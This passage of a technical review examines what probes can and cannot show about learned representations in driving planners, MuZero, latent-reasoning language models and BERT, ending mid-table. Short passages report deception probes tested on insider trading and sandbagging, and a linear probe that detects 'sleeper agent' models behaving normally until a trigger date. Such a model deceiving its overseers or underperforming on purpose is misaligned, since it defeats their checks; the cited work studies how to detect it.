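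The planner also takes the grid as a direct input, so it doesn't depend only on the perception stage's output. Hu and colleagues describe a case where the tracker misses some objects or gets their direction badly wrong, yet the planned path remains reasonable. This makes the car more robust, but it also means a display of the detected objects may not show what the plan was based on.

### Training with and without perception losses

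Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD with different sets of losses. The tracking and lane scores run from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and how often the planned path hits something.

| Tasks trained | Tracking | Lanes | Distance | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| planning only | – | – | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| tracking and lanes only | 0.355 | 0.301 | – | – |
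| tracking, lanes, motion, planning | 0.366 | 0.303 | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| all, including occupancy | 0.358 | 0.302 | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| all, with separate decoders | 0.356 | 0.302 | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

Adding the planning loss did not noticeably harm perception when the perception losses were kept. The extra tasks also improved planning, but only when the stages were connected. The last row has almost the same perception scores as the row above it but more than twice as many collisions, so systems with similar perception scores can produce quite different plans.

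The planning-only network has no perception scores because it has no perception decoders. Hu and colleagues did not freeze the network and train decoders on its features, so the experiment does not show how much information about cars and lanes those features contain.

In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024) rearranged UniAD so that the planner and the other modules all read the bird's-eye grid in parallel. The planner receives no output from the other modules, but their losses still shape the grid during training. They removed those losses one at a time to measure the effect of each.

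| Loss removed | Distance | Collisions | Off the road | Out of lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| mapping | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| occupancy | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| motion | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Without the mapping loss, the two usual scores, distance and collisions, improved slightly, but the car left its lane more than twice as often. A designer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the network didn't need to learn about lanes.

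When trained with all the losses, PARA-Drive's perception was about as good as UniAD's (0.37 vs. 0.38 for detection and 0.33 vs. 0.30 for lanes). An engineer can switch off the perception and prediction modules after training, which makes the system 2.8 times as fast as UniAD and leaves the plan unchanged. Weng and colleagues say the design does not compromise interpretability. People can read the map and the boxes, but the system does not use them to compute the plan.

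In another test, Weng and colleagues replaced the planner's grid input with the output of the motion module. The average distance was 1.10 m and the collision rate 0.97% with predicted boxes, compared with 0.54 m and 0.14% with the module's internal vectors. The vectors evidently contain useful information that the boxes leave out or make harder to use. Passing only boxes therefore reduces planning accuracy, much as hard concepts can reduce the accuracy of a concept bottleneck.

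### A planner without perception labels

*DriveMamba* (Su, Wu et al., 2026) also tested planning-only training. Its network processes image features together with vectors for road users, map elements and the car itself. The smallest version had an average distance of 0.44 m and a collision rate of 0.15% when trained on all tasks at once, and 0.46 m and 0.20% when trained only on planning. In the same tests, the collision rate was 0.17% for UniAD and 0.22% for VAD, another planner with perception stages. The planning-only network was therefore competitive with systems trained on perception labels.

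Su and colleagues explain that the planning-only version extracts what it needs directly from the sensors. But they report only its planning scores, so nobody can tell whether it represents other cars separately or predicts the path some other way.

Their paper reports both driving and perception scores for networks that kept the perception losses, and the two do not always improve together. When they increased the decoder layers from 3 to 12, the driving score in a simulator rose from 51.1 to 66.5. On recorded street scenes, the detection score fell slightly, from 34.8 to 33.1 out of 100, and the mapping score fell from 50.3 to 46.6. But for objects and lanes within five metres of the human driver's path, detection rose from 48.6 to 55.1 and mapping from 64.7 to 72.2. The deeper networks seem to have become better at perceiving what mattered for the plan and worse at perceiving the rest.

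The order in which the network processes the scene had a similar effect. Starting with whatever lay closest to the planned path produced better plans but clearly worse object detection than going through the scene in rows and columns. The collision rate was 0.17% rather than 0.21%, and the detection score was 26.0 rather than 33.9.

### A perception head used as a probe

The Qwen Team came closer to an ordinary probing experiment in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026). They froze a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and trained a separate head to detect objects, map the road and identify occupied space. They then trained the model and the head together on these tasks and on questions about pictures. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, the detection score rose from 33.5 to 44.0 and the mapping score from 51.2 to 61.0.

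The head had stopped improving before joint training began, so further training of the head alone can't explain the gain. The frozen model already contained usable information about the three-dimensional scene, and joint training made more of it available. The first pair of scores is a probe result, but the second reflects intermediate supervision because joint training changed the model to improve the head's performance.

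A decoder trained only on nuScenes scored 34.1 on that dataset on a combined detection measure, but 16.5 on another dataset, OpenScene. With the same frozen model, a decoder trained on both datasets scored 41.9 on OpenScene. As with the robot policies, a decoder trained only on familiar scenes recovered much less than a new decoder could, although here the two datasets also differ in their cameras and labels.

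The team froze the vision-language model again before training the planner, which fully protects perception because the planning loss cannot change the shared representation. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how end-to-end training on the plan would have changed that representation. The planner's input is the model's internal values instead of the boxes from the perception head, so people can again see the boxes, but they are not a step in the plan.

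### Good plans from a network that sees nothing

Most of the planning figures above come from open-loop tests on nuScenes. The network proposes a path for a recorded moment, and the test compares that path with the one the human driver took. The car never follows the proposed path, so an early mistake cannot lead to a later one.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues trained a small network using only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, and a command such as "turn left", without any pictures.

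| System | Camera pictures | Distance | Collisions | Hits the kerb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small network | no | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, with the car's own motion | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with the car's own motion | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

An earlier network, AD-MLP, had done well using the car's current motion and recent path. Li and colleagues left out the recent path because a human driver had produced it, and the current motion was still nearly enough to do well. This is because about 74% of nuScenes is driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually right.

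They also fed blank images to VAD. Its detection and mapping scores fell to zero, but the distance rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, which is more than the "minor" change they describe, but far less than one would expect from a car with no camera input. When they restored the images and halved the speed given to the network, the distance rose to 3.19 m. VAD perceived the street well by the usual measures, but its plan depended mostly on the speed.

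Perception matters more in harder tests. Weng and colleagues selected 686 moments when the car was turning or changing lanes. AD-MLP's collision rate at those moments was 0.94%, compared with 0.15% for UniAD. Su and colleagues report closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car follows its own plans. AD-MLP completed none of the routes, UniAD completed 16% and the largest DriveMamba completed 38%. A closed-loop score is much better evidence that a network uses the images, but it evaluates only the driving, so it would not reveal that a car stopped for pedestrians because it mistook them for red lights.

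Distance errors from different papers are not directly comparable. Weng and colleagues found that one common method reports the error at three seconds as an average over all moments up to then, which lowers VAD's error from 1.98 m to 1.05 m. They also found that an older way of counting collisions gave recorded human drives a collision rate of 0.38%, because it used a coarse grid and ignored the car's heading.

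### What Waymo and Tesla have said

The companies with cars on public roads have described their systems only in outline. In December 2025, Waymo wrote in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* that the parts of its model exchange learned vectors and can be trained end to end. The model also produces structured outputs, such as objects and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses for safety checks, evaluation and simulation.

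Tesla describes its system as a single network that maps camera images to steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's AI software, said in October 2025 that the network can also produce interpretable outputs, such as objects, road boundaries and occupied space.

Both statements concern what people can read from the networks. To test whether the plan depends on these outputs, an outsider would need to change an internal value and rerun the system, but neither company has released the deployed model. Outsiders also can't see which losses the companies used, so they can't tell whether an accurate object display results from training on driving alone or from years of labelled pictures. Crash statistics don't answer either question, because they measure the whole system.

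### MuZero's imagined positions

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2020) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that plans by predicting the consequences of its moves. MuZero has three learned parts. An encoder turns the board or screen into a hidden state $s^0$. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third function takes a hidden state and predicts its value (the total reward to expect from there) and the policy (the probability of each move). A tree search uses these predictions to choose a move.

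A natural intended meaning for $s^k$ is the position after $k$ moves, but the loss does not ask for it. Apart from a penalty on large parameters, it is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell_r(\text{reward}_k)+\ell_v(\text{value}_k)+\ell_p(\text{policy}_k)\Big],$$

where each term measures the error of one prediction after $k$ imagined moves. No term compares $s^k$ with the board or reconstructs the screen.

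Like any trained head, the later parts of MuZero can undo an invertible change to the hidden state. If the dynamics function also applies the same change to the state it produces, the search works as before. There is therefore no reason to expect a particular number in the hidden state to represent a particular board square.

MuZero may also discard information altogether. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state, one step of planning computes

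$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E\big[r+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ a factor that discounts later rewards. A learned model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both for every member of the set.

For example, suppose a move leads to position A or B with equal chance, with no reward or discounting. If A has a value of 2 and B has a value of 6, the expected value is 4. A model that wrongly predicts that the move leads to a third position, C, whose value is also 4, gives the same answer. But under a different value function, where A is worth 10 and B and C are worth 0, the correct answer is 5 and the model gives 0.

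Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and value functions to the set can only rule models out, and that only the true environment remains once the set includes all of them. MuZero's training covers far fewer, mostly those close to its own policy. Its model can therefore be wrong about moves its search rarely considers, even if it is right about the usual ones.

*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) used MuZero's model to predict how well various policies would do and compared the predictions with results in the real environment. The model did not generalise well to policies not encountered in training, which limited how much planning could improve on MuZero's existing play. The tree search partly hides this problem because it favours moves to which the learned policy assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves.

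Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) decoded MuZero's hidden states directly in *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, using Go on a small board, a version of Gomoku and three Atari games. The decoded positions became less accurate the further ahead the network predicted, but MuZero still played well because planning corrected some of the errors. Decoding was more accurate for the board games than for the Atari games, possibly because nearly every stone on a Go board can affect the result, while much of an Atari screen has no effect on it.

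Guei and colleagues added two losses to MuZero's training. One trained the network to reconstruct the board or screen, and the other trained it to make imagined states match the encoded states of the positions that actually followed. Both losses make the hidden state more likely to keep information that the original loss doesn't require, so the clear pictures they decoded can't establish what an ordinary MuZero keeps. A probe on a frozen, unmodified MuZero would be a more direct test.

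EfficientZero, a 2021 successor to MuZero, also uses a consistency loss between imagined and encoded states, and learns Atari games from much less play. The loss gives the network many more training signals than rewards alone. It trains the imagined states to match the encoder's representations, but it doesn't specify how the encoder should represent a state.

### Vectors in place of written reasoning

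Language models often solve a problem better if they first write out the steps, but this takes time, and many of the words contribute little to the answer. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) replaced the written steps with vectors, a method they called Coconut. An ordinary language model chooses a word, looks up its vector and uses that vector as the next input. In its latent mode, Coconut uses the model's last hidden vector as the next input, without choosing a word.

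The model is trained in stages, starting with problems that have all their steps written out. In the next stage, a fixed number of vectors replaces the first step, and the model learns to predict the remaining steps and the answer. Later stages replace the second step, the third and so on. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the vectors never have labels. The model still gets more supervision than a network trained only on final answers, because it learned from the written steps in earlier stages.

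Hao and colleagues tested the method with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on school arithmetic and logic puzzles that require finding a path through a network of facts. One control kept the staged training but replaced every vector with the same learned filler symbol.

| Training | Arithmetic | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
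| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| staged training with filler symbols | 24.1% | 96.6% |

The stages matter, because without them the vectors brought no improvement over training on the answer alone. Feeding back the vectors added ten points over the filler symbols on arithmetic, but almost nothing on the logic puzzles. Coconut's high score on the puzzles is therefore poor evidence that the fed-back vectors carry the reasoning. A model given filler symbols can still compute at their positions in its other layers.

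Hao and colleagues also looked at what the vectors might stand for. In one problem, the model had to work out how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. When the researchers passed the first vector through the model's ordinary output layer, the likeliest words included "180" and "9". Both are sensible intermediate results, since the answer can be calculated as 3 × 180 or 9 × 60. This is a single example, but it suggests that a vector can hold two possible steps at once.

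Later work gives this idea more support. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer model can search a graph by keeping all the nodes it has reached so far in one vector. Small models they trained developed such vectors, although the training did not require them to follow several paths at once. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a related system, CODI, in which one model learns to solve problems both with vectors and with written steps. An extra loss pulls the model's internal values in the two cases together just before the answer. The researchers could often read correct intermediate results from the vectors, though less reliably for longer problems. Because of the extra loss, CODI is a weaker test of what a model would learn from final answers alone.

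Causal tests have been less favourable to Coconut. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) compares disturbing Coconut's vectors with disturbing written steps. Disturbing the vectors changed the answers much less, and models trained with Coconut also tended to exploit superficial patterns in the test questions. The paper concludes that the vectors act largely as placeholders. That fits the result with filler symbols on logic puzzles, but a small effect could have other causes. The model might store the same result in several places, or the disturbance might miss the directions that matter. A more specific test would replace the code for 180 with the code for 240 and check whether the final answer changes from 540 to 720.

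### What each kind of system can reveal

MuZero's board games are the easiest place to look for an intended meaning. The rules determine the exact position after every move, so a computer can label millions of hidden states automatically, and researchers can train their own versions of MuZero. They can also change one stone in the input and see how the predicted future changes.

Arithmetic problems also have known intermediate results, but often more than one set is valid. If one valid solution computes 9 first and another computes 180 first, a probe that looks for 9 would fail on a model that uses the second solution, even though its reasoning is sound. The question also contains all the numbers needed to work out either result, so an essential baseline is to run the same probe on the model's representation of the question before any latent steps.

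The stakes are highest in driving, but the conditions for such tests are also the worst. Public datasets include human labels for objects and lanes, but not for which of them a driver was responding to. The planning-only versions of UniAD and DriveMamba would be good networks to test with new probes, using an untrained network and one trained on perception as baselines. Replacing the camera images with blank ones can show whether a planner uses its cameras at all, but testing whether it responds to a particular pedestrian requires changing only that pedestrian in the scene.

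## What probe results cannot establish

New probes on a planner's grid or on Coconut's vectors would test what a newly trained decoder can recover from them. Researchers often also want to conclude that the network uses the information, that the information disappears at a later stage, or that a layer represents one property rather than another. These conclusions can be false even if the probe is good and its held-out loss is low.

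### "Decodable, so the network uses it"

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a property has to matter to a task for a probe to find it. They trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then probed the sentence representations for the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A comparison version had the same number of sentence pairs, but with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their networks, where guessing gives 50%.

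| Property | Word vectors at the start | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | pretrained | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Tense | random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | pretrained | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Subject number | random | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | pretrained | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| Object number | random | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Probe accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property varied during training. Much of the information came from word vectors pretrained on a different task, but the probes beat chance even when the word vectors were initialized randomly.

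The control was imperfect because the sentences were selected using an automatic parser whose labels matched the standard ones only 88% to 89% of the time. A test on artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could still detect it in the representations well above chance.

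The best argument for inferring use from decodability is that a small representation can't hold all the information in the input. When the researchers shrank the string network's representation in steps from 600 numbers to 10, the network's accuracy on the task stayed about the same, but the probe became worse at detecting the *c*. Decodability is therefore somewhat better evidence of use in a narrow layer than in a wide one.

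Current models have very wide layers, which can hold information that the answer doesn't need. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked three vision-language models whether a picture contained a particular object, such as a blue cylinder. Linear probes on one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, estimated the number of other objects with an average error of 0.6, compared with 2.0 for the baseline. On ordinary photographs, the probes detected whether a person was present with 94% accuracy (guessing gives 50%), although the question was about something else. Most of this information can't be expressed in a yes-or-no answer, but keeping it is useful in a chat model because the next question may be about the person.

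A probe's weights also can't establish which features matter to the model's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked the internal features of Gemma-2-9B by how closely they align with a truthfulness probe, and again by their importance to the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

### "The probe beats the output, so information was lost on the way"

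A probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a network's activations when the network's output is wrong. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, wrote prompts that assign a word such as "apple" to KEY1 and later "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then ask for KEY1. The filler repeats the wrong word 12 times. When each stretch of filler was 256 tokens long, the small language model Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of 800 trials. In 64% of its failures, it gave a wrong word from a list of about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time.

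Karim and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 2%, or one word in 50. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) uses a stricter baseline in similar experiments, a random pick among the values in the prompt. In the Qwen experiment, the example prompts contain two values in the task with two keys and three in a task where the prompt assigns three values to one key in turn and asks for the first.

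| Task | Filler | Probe accuracy on wrong-word errors | Random choice among values in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| two keys | 256 tokens | 73.9% | 50% |
| two keys | 512 tokens | 39.0% | 50% |
| one key, three values | 256 tokens | 35.4% | 33% |
| one key, three values | 512 tokens | 12.4% | 33% |

Only the 73.9% score is clearly above the stricter baseline, and the probe could have reached it without identifying which word belongs to KEY1. If the model's wrong answer is usually the competing word, a probe that detects both words and picks the one the model doesn't prefer will usually be right on these errors. The low scores are also hard to interpret, because each probe had only about 400 training trials for some 50 words.

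Even if the probe did recover the link between key and word, this would not prove that the model fails to use it. Karim and colleagues argue that a model is "provably failing to use available information" if a probe carries more information about the correct answer than the model's choice does. The inequality behind this argument is correct, but it compares the last layer with a single chosen word. Between the two, the model gives every candidate a score (a logit), and these scores may still contain the answer.

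Ravulapalli and Chadha give a small counterexample. The correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the final state $R$ equals $Z$. The network gives class 0 a score of 0 and class 1 a score of $Z-2$.

| Correct answer | Final state | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Network's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The network always chooses class 0, so it is wrong whenever the answer is 1. A probe on the final state is right on all of these errors. But the score for class 1 is −2 or −1 depending on the answer, so a decoder given only the scores is also always right. The scores therefore contain as much information about the answer as the state does, and adding 1.5 to the score for class 1 would correct every mistake. Looking only at errors can also mislead, because here they all have the answer 1, and a "probe" that ignores the state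 and always outputs 1 would get them all right.

If $S$ stands for the scores and $\hat Z$ for the network's choice, the data processing inequality ranks the uncertainty that each stage leaves about the answer:

$$H(Z\mid \hat Z)\;\ge\;H(Z\mid S)\;\ge\;H(Z\mid R).$$

In the example, these are 0.693, 0 and 0 nats. Comparing a probe with the network's choice involves only the two ends of the chain. The information lost between the state and the scores is $H(Z\mid S)-H(Z\mid R)$, which is zero here.

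Researchers can test whether the scores lose information from the final states by training one decoder on each, using the same trials, and comparing the decoders' losses on held-out data. If the scores kept all the information, ideal decoders would have equal losses. A reliably lower loss for the state decoder would suggest that some information did not reach the scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, with prompts that link six names to six words. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the state decoder's loss was 0.007 nats higher than the score decoder's, with a 95% interval from 0.162 lower to 0.179 higher. That is no detectable difference, but the test could easily have missed a real one because both decoders performed close to chance. They were right on 14% and 18% of the trials, and guessing among the six words gives 17%.

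At an early training checkpoint, the score decoder's loss was 1.81 nats lower than the state decoder's. The scores can't contain more information than the state, because the network computes them from it. The state decoder probably overfitted, since it had many more inputs and only about 20 training examples per word.

Other results suggest that a model's output scores often keep much of the information in its hidden states. In six models that had to track a variable through a Python program, probes found the correct value on many of the trials where the model was wrong, but they never beat the model's own scores. In the experiment by Fedzechkina and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B's two highest scores, usually for "yes" and "no", contained no detectable information about whether a person was in the photograph. A probe given several hundred of the highest scores was right 92% of the time, nearly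 as often as one given the hidden states.

### "Decodable, so the layer represents this property"

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels, which may only correlate with the intended property. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) studied language models used to decide which of two answers is better. On a benchmark where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 such judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, while probes on the same models' internal values reached 84.6%.

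The probes' accuracy does not establish that the judges represent which answer is better. Always preferring the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark, and a probe trained on its labels can learn that rule. After the researchers removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for shuffled labels. A little over half of the original margin over guessing remains, and it may reflect the quality of the answers or a surface feature that nobody measured.

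In another case, the probe mostly finds an earlier value of the property. In one test, Ravulapalli and Chadha used stories in which objects move between boxes. Probes recovered a box's initial contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but its contents after the moves with at most 29% accuracy. The initial and final contents are the same for boxes that never change, so a test set with many such boxes would make the model appear to track the moves.

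Conditional probing handles one known alternative by giving it to both probes. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compare several properties at once by turning the probe around. Their encoding probe predicts the representation from the properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Its score is the share of the representation's variance that it fails to explain:

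$$\text{unexplained variance}=\frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{total sum of squares}}=1-R^2.$$

The researchers fit the probe with all the properties, then refit it with one left out. The increase in unexplained variance is the variance that property explains beyond the others.

For example, suppose a representation has two numbers, $10a$ and $b$, where $a$ stands for the speaker and $b$ for a speech sound, and each is independently 1 or −1. An ordinary probe recovers both $a$ and $b$ without error. The first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so predicting the representation from the sound alone leaves 99% of the variance unexplained, while predicting it from the speaker alone leaves only 1%. If the speaker and the sound always went together, either one would predict both numbers, so leaving out the other would change nothing.

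In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes recovered information that contributed little to the representations. In the top layers of a version trained to identify speakers, they could still recover speech sounds better than the baseline. But in an encoding probe, which predicts the representations from features such as sounds and speaker, leaving out the sounds barely raised the unexplained variance, whereas leaving out the speaker raised it almost to 1. In a version trained to transcribe speech, probes could recover the speaker, but the speaker contributed very little.

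Shen and colleagues also found that grammatical features help predict BERT's representations even when the probe already has the word vectors. They conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond the identity of the words. That is plausible, but their grammatical features include the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives positions as a direct input, so some of the features' contribution may come from position alone.

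The size of a property's contribution doesn't measure how much the output depends on it. A head's answer could depend entirely on $b$ and not at all on $10a$. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is observational, that a linear version can miss other relationships, and that a property described in more detail can appear to contribute more. The method can also compare only the properties that the researchers included.

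### "The probe failed, so the information is absent"

A probe can fail because it is too simple, has too few training examples, or stops training too early. A linear probe can't extract the XOR of two bits even when a layer stores both. The state decoder for the early Pythia checkpoint failed badly, even though its input determined the scores that the better decoder used. Karim and colleagues trained their probes for only 100 steps, so their 12.4% accuracy might have risen with more training.

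A network can use information in a form that a simple decoder misses. In 34 of the 39 judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested, editing a layer could change the verdict even though a linear decoder could not yet read the verdict from that layer. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network for editing and 91% for decoding.

Tests on a model's errors are also limited because a good model makes few of them. In a test on predicting program output, Ravulapalli and Chadha set a minimum of 40 errors per model in advance but got between 7 and 12. The probes did not reach the required score, and the researchers rightly treat the test as too small to show that the information they looked for is absent.

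Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) report a better-supported negative result in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*. They compressed a language model with 752 million parameters by limiting the weights in its main layers to three values, then retrained it on 72 million tokens. The compressed model did badly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and professional subjects, but it answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions, so it might have kept the knowledge and lost only the ability to name the right letter.

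Malik and colleagues first checked their linear probing method on synthetic representations. The probe found the answer every time when they had encoded it linearly, and scored about chance when they had not encoded it at all. They then trained a probe on the network's last layer with 8,000 questions and tested it on 14,042 others.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
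|---|---|---|
| original | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| compressed | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| compressed, then fine-tuned | 26.2% | 24.3% |
| guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Even the small margin over 25% may mean little. The compressed model scored 23.0% by answering "A" almost every time, so "A" is correct for about 23% of the questions. The other letters must then average nearly 26%, so a probe could score that much by always choosing the most common letter.

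The synthetic check shows that the method works on a very easy signal. The original model is a more realistic check, because the same kind of probe found a substantial signal in real representations of the same questions. Together, these checks rule out a simple fault in the method. But the researchers used only linear probes on the last layer, so the compressed model might still hold the knowledge in an earlier layer or in a non-linear form. Their conclusion that specialist knowledge is "substantially absent" is reasonable if it means absent from where the original model kept it. They also don't blame compression alone, because longer retraining might have restored some of the knowledge.

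### "It works on held-out data, so it works elsewhere"

A random split tests the probe on new examples from the same conditions as its training data. If all the pictures come from one city and one camera, the held-out loss estimates how well the probe performs in that city with that camera. It may not predict how well the probe performs on a night scene in another country.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Their probes predicted depth, the number of brackets still open at each point, and distance, how far apart two brackets are in the nesting. On strings that were longer or more deeply nested than those in training, the networks still closed at least 99.4% of distant brackets correctly. The probes' predictions still correlated with the true values,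 but their $R^2$ was negative. For example, if the true depths are 11, 12 and 13 and a probe predicts 7, 7.5 and 8, the correlation is 1, but $R^2$ is negative because the squared error is about 30 times that of always guessing the mean, 12.

In a related experiment, Sharma and colleagues used sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject, with up to three distracting phrases in between. A probe for whether the subject was singular or plural stayed at least 99% accurate under new conditions. A probe for the number of distracting phrases fell to an $R^2$ of −12.3, which means about 13 times the squared error of guessing the average. Both probes used the same network, so one probe's failure under new conditions doesn't mean the others will fail.

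A probe that fails on new data may have learned the wrong features from a representation that also contained the right ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trains deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B using role-playing scenarios and tests them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The paper breaks the model's internal values into components, the independent directions in which they vary most. A search found between 8 and 15 components on which a probe trained only on role-playing did nearly as well as one trained on the new scenarios. The search used labels from the new scenarios, so it helps explain the failure but is less useful for preventing it. A language model that chose components without those labels recovered only part of the improvement.

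A better test leaves out a whole condition, such as a city, a camera or a way of phrasing the question. Ravulapalli and Chadha used different sentence templates for training, validation and testing. Testing on several left-out conditions is more informative than testing on one, but it still can't guarantee performance in an untested condition.

### "The loss is low, so the slot keeps its intended meaning"

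A newly trained decoder learns how to interpret the slot from its training data, so its loss can be near zero even if the slot's meaning has changed. As with the renamed digits, an engineer's display or a fixed rule that relies on the original meaning can then be wrong every time.

Ravulapalli and Chadha probed the language model Olmo-3-7B as it was trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The probe identified which word went with which name in the prompt. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% before this training to 71.4% by the end, when a new probe reached 79.2%. Anyone relying on the original probe would still get 71.4%, regardless of the new probe's accuracy.

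Low average loss can also hide the complete loss of a rare case. Suppose a slot records the type of road user, and the encoder stores wheelchair users in exactly the same way as cyclists. If wheelchair users make up one in a thousand of the two groups together, the best possible decoder gives "wheelchair user" a probability of 0.001 for all of them. Its average loss is

$$-0.001\ln 0.001-0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.008\text{ nats},$$

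although no decoder can tell the two apart. Reporting the loss for each type separately would reveal the problem, since the loss for wheelchair users alone is 6.9 nats.

If the values can't be read as the designer originally intended, a decoder restricted to renaming them or changing their scale can show whether a simple correction would be enough.

### What a probe result does support

Barez and colleagues recommend probes for checking whether information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information and finding hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against using probes to claim that a model uses a property or to evaluate the model's safety. The table gives more specific conclusions, which apply to the conditions tested.

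| Result on new examples | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The probe beats the best guess made without the representation. | The representation contains information about the property, perhaps through something correlated with it. |
| Adding the representation to known correlates lowers the loss. | It contains usable information beyond those correlates. |
| The same kind of probe does better on one layer than on another. | That kind of probe can extract the property more easily from the first layer, given this amount of data. |
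| A decoder of the last layer reliably beats a decoder of the scores on the same trials. | The last layer probably contains information that the scores lack or make harder to extract. |
| The probe fails, although it finds signals of realistic strength in comparable representations. | The representation probably lacks a signal of that kind and strength. |
| An old probe works in a new condition without retraining. | Its reading also holds in that condition. |
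| The designer's original reading has a low loss for every value. | People can read the representation as intended. |

A probe can be useful as a monitor even if the model never uses the direction that the probe reads, because a monitor only has to raise an alarm at the right time. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a date in 2024. The researchers built a linear probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model answers yes or no to a question, such as whether it is doing something dangerous. The probe separated triggered from normal behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

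## Intervention experiments: whether the network uses what a probe finds

To find out whether the head computes its answer from a quantity, a researcher has to change the representation and rerun the rest of the network. The researcher can remove the quantity and check whether the output gets worse, or replace its value with the value from a different input and check whether the output changes as it would under the intended computation. Correcting a concept bottleneck by hand is a simple kind of replacement, because each concept has its own unit. In most networks, researchers first have to locate the quantity.

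### Removing a property

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property scores a representation $z$ with a weighted sum, $w\cdot z$. If $w$ has length 1, subtracting the part of $z$ that lies along it gives

$$z' = z-(w\cdot z)\,w.$$

Now $w\cdot z'=0$ for every input, so the probe can no longer tell the inputs apart, while everything at right angles to $w$ stays the same. Other directions may still carry the property, so researchers train a new probe on $z'$, remove its direction too, and repeat until no new linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. Removing enough directions will damage any network, so they also remove the same number of random directions for comparison.

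In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this method to the last layer of BERT, which represents each word with 768 numbers. They removed six grammatical properties in turn and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the version shown here, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
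|---|---|---|---|---|---|
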